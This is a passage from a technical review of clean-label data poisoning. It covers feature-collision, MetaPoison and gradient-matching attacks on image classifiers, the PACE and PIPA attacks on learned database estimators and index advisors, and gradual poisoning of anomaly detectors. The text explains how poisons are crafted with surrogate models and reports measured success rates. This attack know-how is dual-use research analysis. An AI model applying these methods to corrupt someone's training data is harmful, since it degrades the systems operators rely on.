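Aghakhani and colleagues also averaged several random dropout draws at each step. Their attack's success rate was higher than Convex Polytope's by about 7 percentage points for last-layer fine-tuning and 27 for full fine-tuning. It was also much faster because the attacker did not have to search for weights. To check whether centring the target caused the improvement, they tried nine other sets of fixed weights. More nearly equal weights generally worked better, especially against unfamiliar network designs.

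In a shorter run of the attack, success also rose with the number of poisons among the 500 photographs, from 28% with three to 42.5% with five and 57.75% with ten. Knowledge of the training data mattered at least as much. When the surrogates and the operator's network were trained on entirely different photographs, both polytope attacks succeeded only 20–25% of the time. This test is closer to an outsider's position, although the photographs still came from the same collection.

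### Simulating training from scratch

Collision and polytope attacks need existing features to work on. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, found that feature collision never succeeded when they trained a network from scratch. They went back to the two-level problem and approximated the inner part by simulating two steps of training:

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_0, X), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_1, X)$$

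$$X \leftarrow X - \beta \nabla_X L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2)$$

Here $X$ is the poison, $L_{\text{train}}$ is the training error on poisoned and clean data together, and $L_{\text{adv}}$ is low when the network mislabels the target. The attacker simulates two training steps, works out how the poison affected the result, and adjusts the poison.

Two steps are a tiny part of real training, and poison fitted to one surrogate at one moment did not work on newly initialised networks. MetaPoison therefore uses 24 surrogates at different stages of training, averages the adjustment to the poison over all of them, and restarts each surrogate with new random parameters once it finishes training. The poison then has to steer training in the right direction at every stage and from many starting points. Simulating only a few steps ahead also helps, because a longer simulation accumulates numerical error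 and fits the poison more closely to one training run.

At a poisoning rate of 1%, or 500 photographs, MetaPoison succeeded 40–90% of the time, depending on the network design and the pair of classes. Success fell most steeply between poisoning rates of 1% and 0.1%, although even one altered photograph of a dog occasionally worked. Overall accuracy hardly changed until the poisoning rate reached 10%. The attack was again easier against fine-tuned networks, where about 25 poisoned photographs among 50,000 were enough for it to succeed every time.

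The poison also transferred between designs, but unevenly. When Huang and colleagues crafted it on ResNet20, it worked more than 70% of the time on the two other designs they tried. Poison crafted on one of those, VGG13, worked much less often on ResNet20. They suggest this is because VGG13 lacks batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside a network and may stop the poison from fitting one surrogate too closely.

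Huang and colleagues then tested the poison on Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a classifier on uploaded data without revealing the network's design or training settings. They uploaded CIFAR-10 with the poison they had crafted on ResNet20 and trained 20 models, two for each of ten target birds. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 15% of the time. A 15% rate would be three of the 20 models, so the estimate is very uncertain. Still, the test shows that poison can work on a commercial system whose model the attacker cannot see. The attacker did know all the other training data, because the researchers had uploaded it themselves.

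### Gradient matching

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) found a cheaper way to attack training from scratch in *Witches' Brew*. As Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, explain it, the attacker makes training on the poison resemble training on the target photograph with the wrong label. The objective to minimise is

$$1 - \cos(g_p, g_t)$$

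where $g_p$ is the gradient of the poison's training error with respect to the network's parameters, and $g_t$ is the same gradient for the target photograph with the wrong label attached. This cosine compares two kinds of sample in one network, whereas the alignment $R$ in the analysis by Demontis and colleagues compares two models.

The effect of a single training step shows why this works. A step of size $\eta$ on the poison changes the parameters by $-\eta g_p$, and so changes the target's wrong-label error by about

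$$-\eta \; \lVert g_t \rVert \, \lVert g_p \rVert \cos(g_p, g_t)$$

If the cosine is positive, the network moves towards the wrong label for the target, although it has never trained on the target. Clean photographs of the target's true class usually push the network the other way. The poison's total push grows with the number of poisoned photographs, which helps to explain why the attack succeeds less often at lower poisoning rates.

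The expression also contains the length of $g_p$, which the original objective leaves out. Chen and colleagues point out that correctly labelled photographs tend to have short gradients, since the network already classifies them well. Their version multiplies the original objective by the squared distance between $g_p$ and $g_t$, so that the poison has to match the target's gradient in length as well as direction.

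### How the claims fared in later tests

Published success rates were hard to compare because each team chose its own networks, training settings and amounts of poison. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested the main attacks under the same conditions in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, and Aghakhani and colleagues describe the results. Bullseye Polytope did best when only the last layer was fine-tuned. When networks were trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, gradient matching succeeded 26% of the time and every other attack less than 3%. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, Bullseye Polytope reached 44%, 12 percentage points ahead of gradient matching, even though its designers built it for fine-tuning. The ranking of attacks on one dataset therefore does not reliably predict their ranking on another.

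Chen and colleagues later ran several attacks on the same benchmark, always crafting the poison on ResNet-18 and testing it on three designs.

| Attack | ResNet-18 (%) | MobileNetV2 (%) | VGG11 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullseye Polytope | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Gradient matching, one surrogate | 45 | 36 | 8 |
| Gradient matching, four surrogates | 55 | 37 | 7 |
| Chen and colleagues' version, one surrogate | 52 | 42 | 20 |
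| Chen and colleagues' version, four surrogates | 61 | 57 | 19 |

The four surrogates had the same design and differed only in their random starting parameters. With the original objective, they improved success on ResNet-18 but not on VGG11. An outsider who does not know the operator's design would probably gain more by using surrogates with different designs, as Zhu and colleagues did.

Training settings can matter as much as the design. Many operators train on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of their photographs, which is called data augmentation. In another test by Chen and colleagues, the original gradient matching succeeded 82% of the time when both the attacker and the operator used augmentation, but 12% of the time when only the attacker did. An attacker who cannot see the training process has to guess this setting and many others.

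Success rates can also vary widely between targets. Xu and colleagues used gradient matching to try to get each of 100 airplane photographs classified under each of the nine wrong labels. They poisoned 1% of the training data and gave the attacker full knowledge of the model. The attacks succeeded 79% of the time on average, but 59% of them succeeded in all eight training runs, while 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of the runs.

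To predict which photographs would be difficult to poison, Xu and colleagues trained networks on clean data 100 times and counted how often they classified each photograph correctly during training. The attack succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 airplanes that the networks classified correctly most often, and 94% of the time on the 50 they classified correctly least often. The finished model's confidence could not replace this measure, because some photographs it classified with near certainty were easy to poison. In a test on dogs, the gap between easy and hard targets widened as the poisoning rate fell.

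| Poisoning rate | Success on hard dogs (%) | Success on easy dogs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96 | 99 |
| 0.75% | 96 | 100 |
| 0.5% | 74 | 96 |
| 0.25% | 59 | 95 |
| 0.1% | 26 | 66 |

Xu and colleagues found that the clean model already assigned the attacker's desired label in 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of a photograph and a wrong label. They excluded these when comparing wrong labels, and an evaluation that includes them will overstate the poison's effect. Their measure of difficulty did not consistently predict success on TinyImageNet, probably because 500 photographs per class were too few for the networks to learn well.

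Most of these tests use the same photograph to craft the poison and to check for success, but a real object looks different from one photograph to the next. Aghakhani and colleagues therefore tested their attack on 14 cars photographed from many angles. When only the last layer was fine-tuned, crafting the poison from five views of a car instead of one raised the success rate on unseen views by more than 16 percentage points, to about 50%.

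Chen and colleagues found the same problem when training models from scratch. When they gave gradient matching a single view of a car, it worked only on similar views. With ten views and 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, gradient matching averaged 64% success across four network designs and their own version averaged 83%, but each surrogate had the same design as the operator's model. When they crafted the poison on VGG11 and tested it on three other designs, the averages fell to 51% and 72%. These attacks altered pixels by up to 16 steps on the usual 255-step scale, twice MetaPoison's limit if its small colour changes are excluded. They worked poorly with changes smaller than 8 steps.

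The evidence still supports the claim that altering 1% of the training data, with every label correct, can change a network's answer for a chosen photograph, even when the network trains from scratch. The attack can also work on a network the attacker has not seen, but anywhere from a few percent to most attempts may succeed, depending on how well the attacker guesses the design, the training settings and the data. The early success rates of 50% and 100% apply to fine-tuning on small datasets and are poor estimates for a system that retrains all its parameters on a large log.

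### Poison meant to lower accuracy overall

Lowering a network's overall accuracy with correctly labelled images is much harder than controlling its answer for one photograph, because the network still learns the right answers from the clean images. MetaPoison could often control the answer for a chosen photograph, but poisoning 1% of the training images had a negligible effect on overall accuracy.

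Blum and colleagues proved a limit on overall error that is inversely proportional to the number of honest samples, which suggests why an attacker may have to alter so many images. Altering half of 50,000 photographs leaves 25,000 honest ones and only doubles the limit. Altering 90% multiplies it by ten, and altering 99% multiplies it by a hundred. The limit is too loose to predict a large network's error, but the same reasoning suggests that altering a modest share of the images will increase overall error only a little.

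One way to do general damage is to plant a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label during training but is absent in use. *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud* (Lazrag, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack of this kind on point clouds, which are sets of points on an object's surface, like those a laser scanner measures. The attacker rotates every object by an amount specific to its class. If all chairs tilt one way and all tables another, a network can learn the tilt instead of the shape, and it then fails on upright furniture.

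The tilt doesn't help a network classify objects that the attacker left upright, so to fit those it has to learn their shapes. The attack therefore works best when nearly all the objects are tilted. It could transfer well without a surrogate, since the tilt is in the data itself and many kinds of network can learn it easily. But it suits an attacker who controls a whole dataset, and a cluster user who submits 5% of the jobs cannot give every job a misleading feature.

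Lazrag and colleagues studied intermediate poisoning rates, from zero to 40%, with an attacker who has no surrogate model and knows nothing about the operator's training. They trained classifiers to distinguish two kinds of object, using 1,500 shapes of each, and altered shapes of only one kind while keeping their labels. If the rate refers to the whole training set, 40% means that they altered 1,200 of the 1,500 shapes of that kind. They also trained a generator on the poisoned shapes to produce more training data, because some earlier studies had suggested this step dilutes poison. The poison carried over into the generated shapes and disturbed the decisions of classifiers trained on them. This result matters to operators who expand their data artificially, but few outsiders could supply close to 40% of a busy system's log.

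An attacker with more freedom and knowledge can still do general damage at low poisoning rates, as in the attack by Lu and colleagues on ResNet-18.

### From photographs to priorities

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers, and an attacker can change nearly all of them slightly without changing what it shows. A job on a cluster may have only a dozen features, and changing its input size or number of processors also changes how long it runs, which the scheduler records as the job's label. The attacker therefore has far fewer ways to make one job resemble another inside the model while keeping the label the attacker wants. High success rates on photographs do not show that the same attack is possible on jobs or queries.

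Most of these networks also fitted their training photographs almost perfectly, which gave a few poisoned photographs a lot of influence. Job running times are noisy, so a sensible model averages over similar jobs instead of reproducing each one. Averaging should weaken a single poisoned job when there are many honest ones like it, but it protects rare kinds of job less. None of the image tests measured how genuine but unrepresentative samples affect a model that cannot represent the true relationship.

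Success is also measured differently. An attack on an image classifier succeeds when the classifier's answer changes, for example from "frog" to "ship". In a queue, raising a job's predicted time from 10 to 15 minutes makes no difference if the next job is predicted to take an hour, but it can move the job behind hundreds of others if they are predicted to take 12 minutes. The damage depends on all the competing jobs, which change from day to day, so a success rate for single labels cannot be converted into a number of lost places.

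Chen and colleagues ran the image experiment closest to an attack on a group of jobs, targeting a whole bird species. They used 20 photographs of the species to craft the poison and tested it on the others. The operator's network, a ResNet-18, mislabeled 71% of the unseen photographs when 1% of the data was poisoned and the attacker's surrogate had the same design. Correctly labeled poison can therefore affect a group of similar cases. The experiment still relied on altered pixels and a single round of training, and the attacker knew the network's design.

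## Experiments on systems that rank, plan and allocate

Of the systems tested in experiments, databases are the most like the cluster's scheduler. Some databases learn from their users' queries and measure every label themselves, so an attacker with an ordinary account can add training samples but cannot choose their labels.

In *Learned Systems Security*, Schuster, Zhou and colleagues (2022) surveyed software in which a model's predictions affect speed or memory use but not the answers. They point out that most poisoning research assumes the attacker can change labels directly, or set the rewards when a system learns from rewards. Few studies had examined attackers who control only the inputs. Two attacks published in 2024, one on row-count estimators and one on index advisors, test what such attackers can do.

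### Databases that learn from their own queries

A database can usually answer a query in several ways. To find last month's orders from customers in Leeds, it can go through the month's orders and look up each customer's city, or go through the customers in Leeds and look up their orders. The faster plan is usually the one that handles fewer rows, so the database uses a row-count estimator, also called a cardinality estimator, to choose a plan. A poor estimate can lead to a slow plan, but the user still gets the right answer.

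Researchers often measure the accuracy of these estimates by Q-error, which is the larger of the estimated and true counts divided by the smaller. A perfect estimate has a Q-error of 1. If 500 rows match, estimates of 50 and 5,000 both have a Q-error of 10.

An index advisor decides which database columns to index. An index is a sorted list of a column's values that lets the database find matching rows without reading the whole table. Indexes take up space, so an operator can keep only a few. The advisor examines a set of queries, called a workload, and picks the columns whose indexes would save the most work. It learns to rank columns, and an attacker does harm by moving the best columns down that ranking.

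### Inferring the estimator's design

*PACE* attacks estimators that learn from past queries. The attacker knows how the database's tables are organised, but not the estimator's design, parameters or training queries, or the stored data. They can send queries and count the rows that match. They can also use a standard command that displays the database's own estimate, and the attack depends on this command. Schuster and colleagues expected surrogates to be difficult to build for learned systems, because outsiders usually see only how fast the system runs, not what its model predicts.

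The attacker first trains six candidate models, ranging from a linear model to recurrent neural networks, on randomly generated queries. They then send test queries to the database, varying the number of columns and the range of values, and record the error and delay of each estimate. Recurrent networks, for example, take longer when a query involves more columns. The attacker picks the candidate whose errors and delays most resemble the target's. In tests where the target always had one of the six candidate designs, this method identified the right one 87.5% of the time.

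Next, the attacker trains a surrogate of the chosen design to minimise

$$\sum_x \big[\, Q(f_s(x), f_b(x)) + Q(f_s(x), y) \,\big]$$

where $f_s(x)$ is the surrogate's estimate for query $x$, $f_b(x)$ is the target's, $y$ is the true count and $Q$ is the Q-error. The first term makes the surrogate copy the target's estimates, including its mistakes. The second brings it closer to the true counts, which the target also learned from. Adding the second term made the attack 32.3% more effective than copying alone.

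In tests on vehicle registrations from New York, guessing the model's design wrongly weakened the attack by less than 10% on average. The largest drop was 32%, when the attacker used a linear surrogate for a recurrent network. Misjudging the number or size of the network's layers weakened the attack by about 6%.

Poison for image classifiers often lost much more of its effect than the poison in *PACE* did when the target model had an unfamiliar design. This is probably partly because the attacker in *PACE* only needed to make many estimates worse, which requires less precision than causing one chosen mistake. That attacker could also get true labels for any number of queries from the target's own tables.

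### Crafting queries that make an update harmful

The attacker looks for poisoned queries $X_p$ that solve

$$\max_{X_p} \sum_{(x,y) \in T} Q(f_{w_K}(x), y), \qquad w_e = w_{e-1} - \alpha \nabla_w \sum_{(x,y) \in X_p} Q(f_{w_{e-1}}(x), y)$$

Here $T$ is a set of test queries, and $w_0$ and $w_K$ are the estimator's parameters before and after $K$ steps of training on the poison. The experiments used $K = 10$. As in MetaPoison, the attacker approximates the two-level problem by simulating a few training steps on a surrogate.

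Attackers cannot adjust a query as freely as a pixel, because a query may join only certain tables and the lower limit of each range must stay below the upper one. *PACE* therefore trains a generator, a neural network that turns random numbers into queries. The generator chooses which tables to join, then a lower limit and a width for each range, so the upper limit can never be too low. The attacker alternates between short updates to the surrogate and to the generator. This was 9.7 times faster than training each one fully before returning to the other, and it made the attack 20.6% more effective.

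The labels are clean because the database counts the rows itself. The attacker needs the true counts to craft the poison but never submits them as labels.

To make the poison resemble ordinary queries, the attacker trains an anomaly detector on past queries. This network learns to reconstruct normal queries and reconstructs unusual ones poorly. Whenever a generated query's reconstruction error exceeds 5%, the attacker adjusts the generator to reduce it. In tests on the vehicle data, this lowered the statistical distance between poisoned and past queries by 72% and weakened the attack by only 7.6%. *PACE* did not test the poison against a filter run by the database, so the 72% does not show how often the poison would escape detection.

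This step also weakens the claim that the attack is black-box. The attacker is assumed to be unable to see the training queries, but needs past queries to train the detector. The attacker also needs $T$, which requires knowing or guessing what honest users will ask.

A shared database may leak some of this information. Schuster and colleagues attacked BAO, a query optimiser that learns which plans run fastest. By timing a query, they could reliably infer whether someone had run it before. But confirming a guess about one query is much easier than collecting a representative sample of all users' queries.

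### What a 178-fold loss of accuracy means

*PACE* reports that the attack made estimates 178 times less accurate and the database ten times slower. It measured accuracy on 1,000 test queries per model and running time on 20 queries that join several tables. The slowdowns below are calculated from the running times it gives for five neural-network designs.

| Data | Average increase in Q-error | Average slowdown | Range of slowdowns |
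|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (films) | 370-fold | 4.9-fold | 1.9 to 8.8 |
| TPC-H (a standard benchmark) | 138-fold | 6.9-fold | 4.0 to 8.9 |
| STATS (a question-and-answer site) | 89-fold | 9.0-fold | 7.6 to 11.6 |

The average slowdown over all 15 cases is about sevenfold, so the reported tenfold figure is near the top of the range. Queries slowed down the least on the data where accuracy fell the most. A wrong estimate matters only if it changes the database's plan, and once the plan is bad, a worse estimate may do no further harm.

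The size of the effect probably depends on how the database updates its estimator. *PACE* used 450 poisoned queries and described them as 5% of the 10,000 or so training queries, but its simulated update trains only on the poisoned ones. Updating the real target took roughly twice as long each time the number of poisoned queries doubled, which suggests that the real update also left out clean queries and so had a poisoning rate of 100%.

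On the cluster, this would mean a Sunday update based only on the attacker's jobs. A database that updates itself after every few hundred queries might come close to this if an attacker sent a burst of queries at a quiet time. A database that mixes old queries into each update would dilute the poison, probably by a lot, but *PACE* did not measure the effect.

Updating the model on poison alone also explains how correctly labeled data could do so much damage. Blum and colleagues proved a limit on overall error, but it holds only if the new model still agrees with all the honest samples. An estimator that trains only on the latest queries may not agree with them, so it can lose accuracy on the old queries.

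Updating the model on random queries with the same procedure did little harm, so the small update was not harmful in itself. When a simple neural network estimated row counts for the film data, the 20 test queries took 560 seconds before the attack, 586 after an update on random queries and 2,412 after an update on the poison. The random queries came from the same kind of workload as the training queries, so they should have been harmless.

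A simpler generator that only looked for queries the current surrogate got wrong raised the time to 1,634 seconds. An attacker could therefore do considerable harm without simulating the update, but simulating it made the attack stronger. On average, the full attack increased Q-error about twice as much as the simpler version.

On the vehicle data, the linear model's Q-error at the 95th percentile rose only from 5.14 to 5.19, while the simple neural network's rose from 1.3 to 45. *PACE* attributes the linear model's small change to its small number of parameters. In the earlier example, one correctly labelled job reversed a linear ranking because it lay far outside the normal range and the operators refitted the model completely. A single query has much less influence in *PACE*, which scales every limit in a query to between 0 and 1 and takes only ten update steps.

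### Demoting an index advisor's best choices

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Updatable Learning-based Index Advisors against Poisoning Attack*, tested four index advisors that learn by choosing indexes and measuring how much those indexes reduce the work needed to run a set of queries. This reduction is the advisor's reward and acts as a label. The attacker can only submit valid queries and cannot set the reward. Zheng and colleagues call their attack PIPA and present it as a stress test for operators.

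In the probing stage, the attacker gives the advisor a workload, sees which columns it recommends indexing, and measures the workload's cost with and without those indexes. Suppose a workload costs 100 without indexes and 60 with the four that the advisor recommends. Each of the four columns then scores 0.1 for that round, which is the 40% saving divided by four. A column's final score is its average over all rounds, counting zero whenever the advisor leaves it out. The attacker favours low-scoring columns in the next workload, because they are more likely to change the ranking. Four rounds were enough for the strongest attack on one advisor.

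In the injection stage, the attacker asks a language model, trained to write queries that benefit from indexes on given columns, for queries that suit columns in the middle of the ranking. The attacker keeps only the queries that run faster with indexes on these columns than with an index on the top column. The operator then retrains the advisor on the honest and poisoned queries together. The measured rewards favour the indexes on mid-ranked columns because the poisoned queries do run faster with them.

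Poison based on mid-ranked columns can do more damage than poison based on columns at the bottom of the ranking. Some bottom-ranked columns make useless indexes for any query, and some advisors rule them out before training. A very poor choice can also cause an advisor to keep searching. In one case, poison based on low-ranked columns reduced an advisor's reward to between 0 and 5. The advisor then tried other columns at random and eventually found the best one again. With poison based on mid-ranked columns, the reward stayed at around 10, which was high enough that the advisor stopped searching.

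### How much worse the advice became

Zheng and colleagues open with an example in which 1% of the training queries are poisoned.

| Situation | Cost of the same honest workload |
|---|---|
| No indexes | 1,224,504 |
| Indexes chosen before the attack | 917,628 |
| Indexes chosen after PIPA | 1,101,153 |
| Indexes chosen after adding queries from SQLsmith | 917,628 |

SQLsmith is a program that generates valid queries without considering which indexes suit them. The advisor recommended the same two indexes after training on its queries as before. After PIPA, it replaced one of them with an index on another column, and the cost rose by 20%. Zheng and colleagues measure the damage as the share of the indexes' benefit that the attack removes:

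$$AD = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{c_{\text{none}} - c_{\text{before}}} = \frac{1{,}101{,}153 - 917{,}628}{1{,}224{,}504 - 917{,}628} \approx 0.60$$

The poisoned advisor was still better than having no indexes, but it had lost 60% of its value. That loss was larger than is typical. In repeated tests with one poisoned query for every 100 honest ones, PIPA harmed every advisor, but the largest average loss was 32%.

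The main experiments used equal numbers of poisoned and honest queries, a poisoning rate of 50%. Averaged over repeated runs, the loss was 0.2 to 0.6 higher with PIPA than with random valid queries or queries built from the normal templates. In some tests, adding queries from the normal templates or queries written for randomly chosen columns improved one advisor's performance by up to 40%. A larger and more varied training set can help, so an operator cannot assume that unfamiliar queries will harm the model.

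The advisors differed greatly in how easily PIPA misled them. DRLindex, usually the most vulnerable, represents the workload as a large table, mostly zeros, showing which query uses which column. Zheng and colleagues suggest that it learns little about columns that honest queries rarely use, so poison involving those columns can change its parameters dramatically. SWIRL resisted better at very high poisoning rates because it ignores columns that do not appear in the training workload. In the case Zheng and colleagues describe, another round of training on honest queries also restored SWIRL's best indexes.

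### Whether probing counts as using a surrogate

In PIPA's probing stage, the attacker builds a ranking from the advisor's answers, then uses it to choose poison. This ranking is a simple description of the target and partly serves the purpose of a surrogate. PIPA does not use a surrogate in the sense of *PACE* or the image attacks, because it doesn't train a copy of the advisor or simulate its retraining.

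PIPA's column ranking was accurate enough for the attack. Zheng and colleagues compared PIPA with a version that read the column order directly from the advisor's parameters, and the two did similar damage. PIPA did more damage to one advisor, whose parameters gave a non-zero weight to only four columns and so contained little information about the rest.

The query writer is closer to a surrogate. Zheng and colleagues trained it on pairs of queries and the indexes SWIRL recommended for them. When the target was another advisor, SWIRL's recommendations stood in for a good advisor's choices. When the target was SWIRL, the attacker had already learned from the same design. PIPA therefore only partly meets the condition, and its success is weak evidence that poison crafted on one model will work on another.

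Probing may also be difficult, because the attacker has to submit workloads, see the recommended indexes and compare performance with and without them. A database administrator can do this, but an ordinary user of a shared database may never see the advisor's recommendations. Such a user would have to infer them from changes in speed, which would be slower and less certain.

### Learned indexes and the positions of keys

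Machine learning can also replace the index itself. An index stores keys, such as customer numbers, in sorted order and must find any key's position quickly. A learned index uses a model to predict the position, then searches nearby for the exact place. Each key's label is its rank in the sorted list, which the system knows with certainty.

Suppose an index holds the keys 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100. Their ranks run from 1 to 10, and a straight line predicts all of them exactly. An attacker adds the key 11, which takes rank 2 and raises the ranks of the nine keys above it by one. After the attacker also adds 12, 13, 14 and 15, the key 20 has rank 7 and the key 100 has rank 15. The best straight line is now wrong by about one place on average for the original ten keys, and by nearly three places for the key 10. The index has to search further, although every key is genuine and every rank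 is correct.

Here each new key changes the correct labels of many honest samples, whereas an extra query used to poison a row-count estimator leaves the row counts of other queries unchanged. The guarantee of Blum and colleagues does not apply, because it assumes a fixed rule that the honest samples already obey. A more flexible model would help in this example, since two straight segments would predict most of the ranks well, but it would take more memory.

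Schuster and colleagues credit *The Price of Tailoring the Index to Your Data* (Kornaropoulos, Ren and Tamassia, 2022) with the first poisoning attack on learned indexes. According to *PACE*, the attack assumed full knowledge of the target and considered only linear regression. It therefore shows that correctly ranked keys can harm a linear regression model, but does not test whether an attacker who cannot see the model could find such keys.

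Schuster and colleagues attacked ALEX, a learned index designed to be fast on average, with no worst-case guarantee. They found sequences of keys that made its memory use grow exponentially, crashing it within seconds on a machine with 16 GB of memory and in about ten minutes on one with 512 GB. They found the attack by analysing ALEX's design, and it exploits how ALEX reorganises itself as keys arrive. The attack shows that genuine inputs can disable a learned system, but it provides little evidence about poison that transfers from a surrogate.

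They also studied PGM, another learned index, which guarantees a limit on the average time per operation even for the worst sequence of inputs. This guarantee can protect against slowdowns, but it did not keep the stored data private. An attacker who timed queries for their own keys could infer how other users' keys were distributed. An outsider would need this kind of information to build a surrogate.

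### Forecasts, plans and shared rewards

Systems that forecast, plan or allocate get their labels in different ways, which determines whether an outsider can poison them without false labels. For example, a mobile operator might use a model to predict the traffic at each base station and allocate capacity to match. The label is the traffic that later arrives. It stays correct if an attacker sends real traffic at unusual times, but not if the attacker makes a base station report traffic that never existed.

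Some planners use a world model, which predicts the result of each possible action so that the planner can compare them. Suppose a warehouse robot learns such a model from its own journeys, and an attacker repeatedly blocks one aisle with an object the robot's sensors miss. The log correctly records slow journeys through that aisle, so the model learns to predict them, and the robot avoids the aisle even after the object has gone. As with the cluster jobs that contained a hidden setting, the records are accurate, but the model's features leave out the cause. Adding false slow journeys to the log would have a similar effect but would not be clean-label poisoning.

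Electricity grids are a less obvious case. A learned power-flow optimiser predicts the cheapest way to run the generators to meet a given pattern of demand, and its developers can train it on answers from a conventional solver. If an attacker falsifies a meter reading, the solver still finds the right answer for the false demand, so the training pair is correct and does not contradict any pair based on genuine readings. It can only make the model fit demand patterns that never occur at the expense of real ones, which should do little harm if the model is flexible enough to fit both.

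An attacker can also exploit systems that learn from rewards. Schuster and colleagues note that some systems can measure the effect of each decision separately, while in others many decisions contribute to one measured outcome. Suppose the cluster's scheduler learned from the average wait over a week, and started short jobs first in one week and large jobs first in the next. An attacker who flooded the queue only in the first week would make starting short jobs first look worse. The measured wait would be correct, but the scheduler would attribute the delay caused by the attacker's jobs to its own policy.

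### Clicks as false labels

Search engines and shops can use clicks to learn how to order results, a method called online learning to rank. The system shows a list, records which results people click, and moves those results up for later users. An attacker can poison the system by clicking on their own product or ignoring a rival's.

Whether false clicks count as clean-label poisoning depends on what the label means. The log is accurate in recording that somebody clicked, but the system uses the click as evidence that a result was relevant to an interested user, which is false for the attacker's clicks. An honest person judging the results would label them differently, so false clicks are closer to flipped labels than to the poison in *PACE*.

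Correct labels limit an attacker only when the system measures the quantity it needs to predict. A cluster scheduler that learns from running times does this, because the clock measures how long a job took whatever the user's motive. If the scheduler learned instead from users' ratings of how urgent their jobs were, an attacker could lie.

### Which attacks meet the four conditions

An attack represents the full threat only if the attacker cannot see the model, every label is correct, a surrogate guides the choice of poison, and the target updates on that poison. PACE comes closest, but its attacker needs past queries and its target appears to have updated on poison alone. PIPA is better evidence that poison can do harm even when honest queries greatly outnumber it.

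| Attack | Black-box | Clean label | Surrogate-crafted | Retrained target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PACE*, on row-count estimators | Mostly; the attacker sees estimates and needs past queries | Yes; the database counts the rows | Yes | Yes, apparently on poison alone |
| Zheng and colleagues, on index advisors | Yes, but the attacker sees recommendations and costs | Yes; the system measures the rewards | Partly; a probed ranking and a query writer trained on one advisor's choices | Yes, on honest and poisoned queries |
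| Kornaropoulos and colleagues, on learned indexes | No | Yes; the ranks are correct | No | Yes, on a set of keys that includes the poison |
| Schuster and colleagues, on ALEX | No; the attack relies on ALEX's design | Yes; the keys are genuine | No | Partly; ALEX reorganises itself as keys arrive |

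## Experiments over many rounds of retraining

In most of the experiments on image classifiers and databases, the researchers retrained the model once and then measured the damage. An operator who retrains every week gives the attacker more chances to poison the model, but also adds more clean data that can outweigh the poison. Whether the harm builds up, levels off or fades depends on how long poisoned samples stay in the training data, whether the attacker keeps adding more, and whether the poisoned model influences which data the system collects next.

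### What remains of a burst

In the earlier example, an attacker submitted 50 of the cluster's 1,000 jobs in a single week. The table places those 50 jobs in the fifth of ten equal rounds and shows their weight under three ways of retraining. In the last column, the operators update the old model instead of refitting it, each time giving the newest round a weight of 20% and the old model 80%.

| After round | All data kept (%) | Last four rounds kept (%) | Model updated (%) |
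|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.63 | 1.25 | 0.51 |
| 9 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.33 |

The burst makes up 5% of its own round but only 0.5% of all ten rounds combined. In the updated model, the burst's weight shrinks by a fifth each round but never reaches zero.

If the attacker supplies 5% of every round instead, the poisoning rate stays at 5% whether the operators keep all the data or only the last four rounds. The weight in the updated model climbs to about 4.5% by round ten. Holding the poisoning rate steady takes 500 jobs rather than 50. With the same kind of poison at a constant rate, the harm should level off. In the earlier ranking example, the harm kept growing because each accepted job widened the refitted filter and let in a more extreme job.

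The last column is an idealisation, because a neural network's parameters are not a weighted average of past fits. Later data may erase one effect of the poison quickly and leave another almost untouched. A backdoor could last especially long if its trigger never appears in unpoisoned data, because no example would then train the model to ignore it. Zhao and colleagues list continual learning, in which a model keeps training on new data without starting over, as one setting where poisoning needs more research.

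### How far steady poison can push a detector

Several studies of gradual poisoning concern anomaly detectors, programs that learn what normal data look like and flag anything else. An attacker can try to widen the range of data the detector accepts as normal a little at each retraining. Researchers call this a boiling-frog attack, after the story of a frog that does not notice the water around it slowly heating.

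A very simple detector stores $n$ past data points, computes their centre $c$, and raises an alert when a new point lies further than $r$ from it. Earlier work had assumed that such a detector keeps all its data, while *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) analysed one that keeps a fixed number of points. As *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) explains, each new point $x$ then replaces an old point $x_i$ and moves the centre to

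$$c' = c + \frac{1}{n}(x - x_i)$$

Suppose the detector discards old points at random, and an attacker who supplies all the new data always submits points at the edge of the accepted region. Each poisoned point moves the centre by $r/n$ on average. With 1,000 stored points, moving the centre by three times $r$ takes about 3,000 poisoned points. If the detector keeps everything, each new point moves the centre less than the one before, and the same shift takes about 19,000.

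Honest data set a limit. If the attacker supplies a share $p$ of the new points, and the honest ones still average to the original centre, then the expected movement per point is

$$\frac{1}{n}\big[\, p\,r - (1-p)\,d \,\big]$$

where $d$ is how far the centre has already moved. The movement stops when $d = rp/(1-p)$. An attacker who supplies 5% of the data can shift the centre by only about 5% of $r$, however many rounds they continue, while one who supplies half can shift it by the whole of $r$. Keeping more data slows the shift without changing where it stops. However, the limit assumes that $r$ is fixed. A detector that also recalculates $r$ from poisoned data can become more permissive each round, and the limit then no longer holds.

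### Three weeks of extra traffic

An early experiment showed harm building up over several weeks. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, attacked a detector that monitored traffic on Abilene, a backbone network with 12 sites. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in the data. It raised an alert when traffic did not fit a combination of four such patterns.

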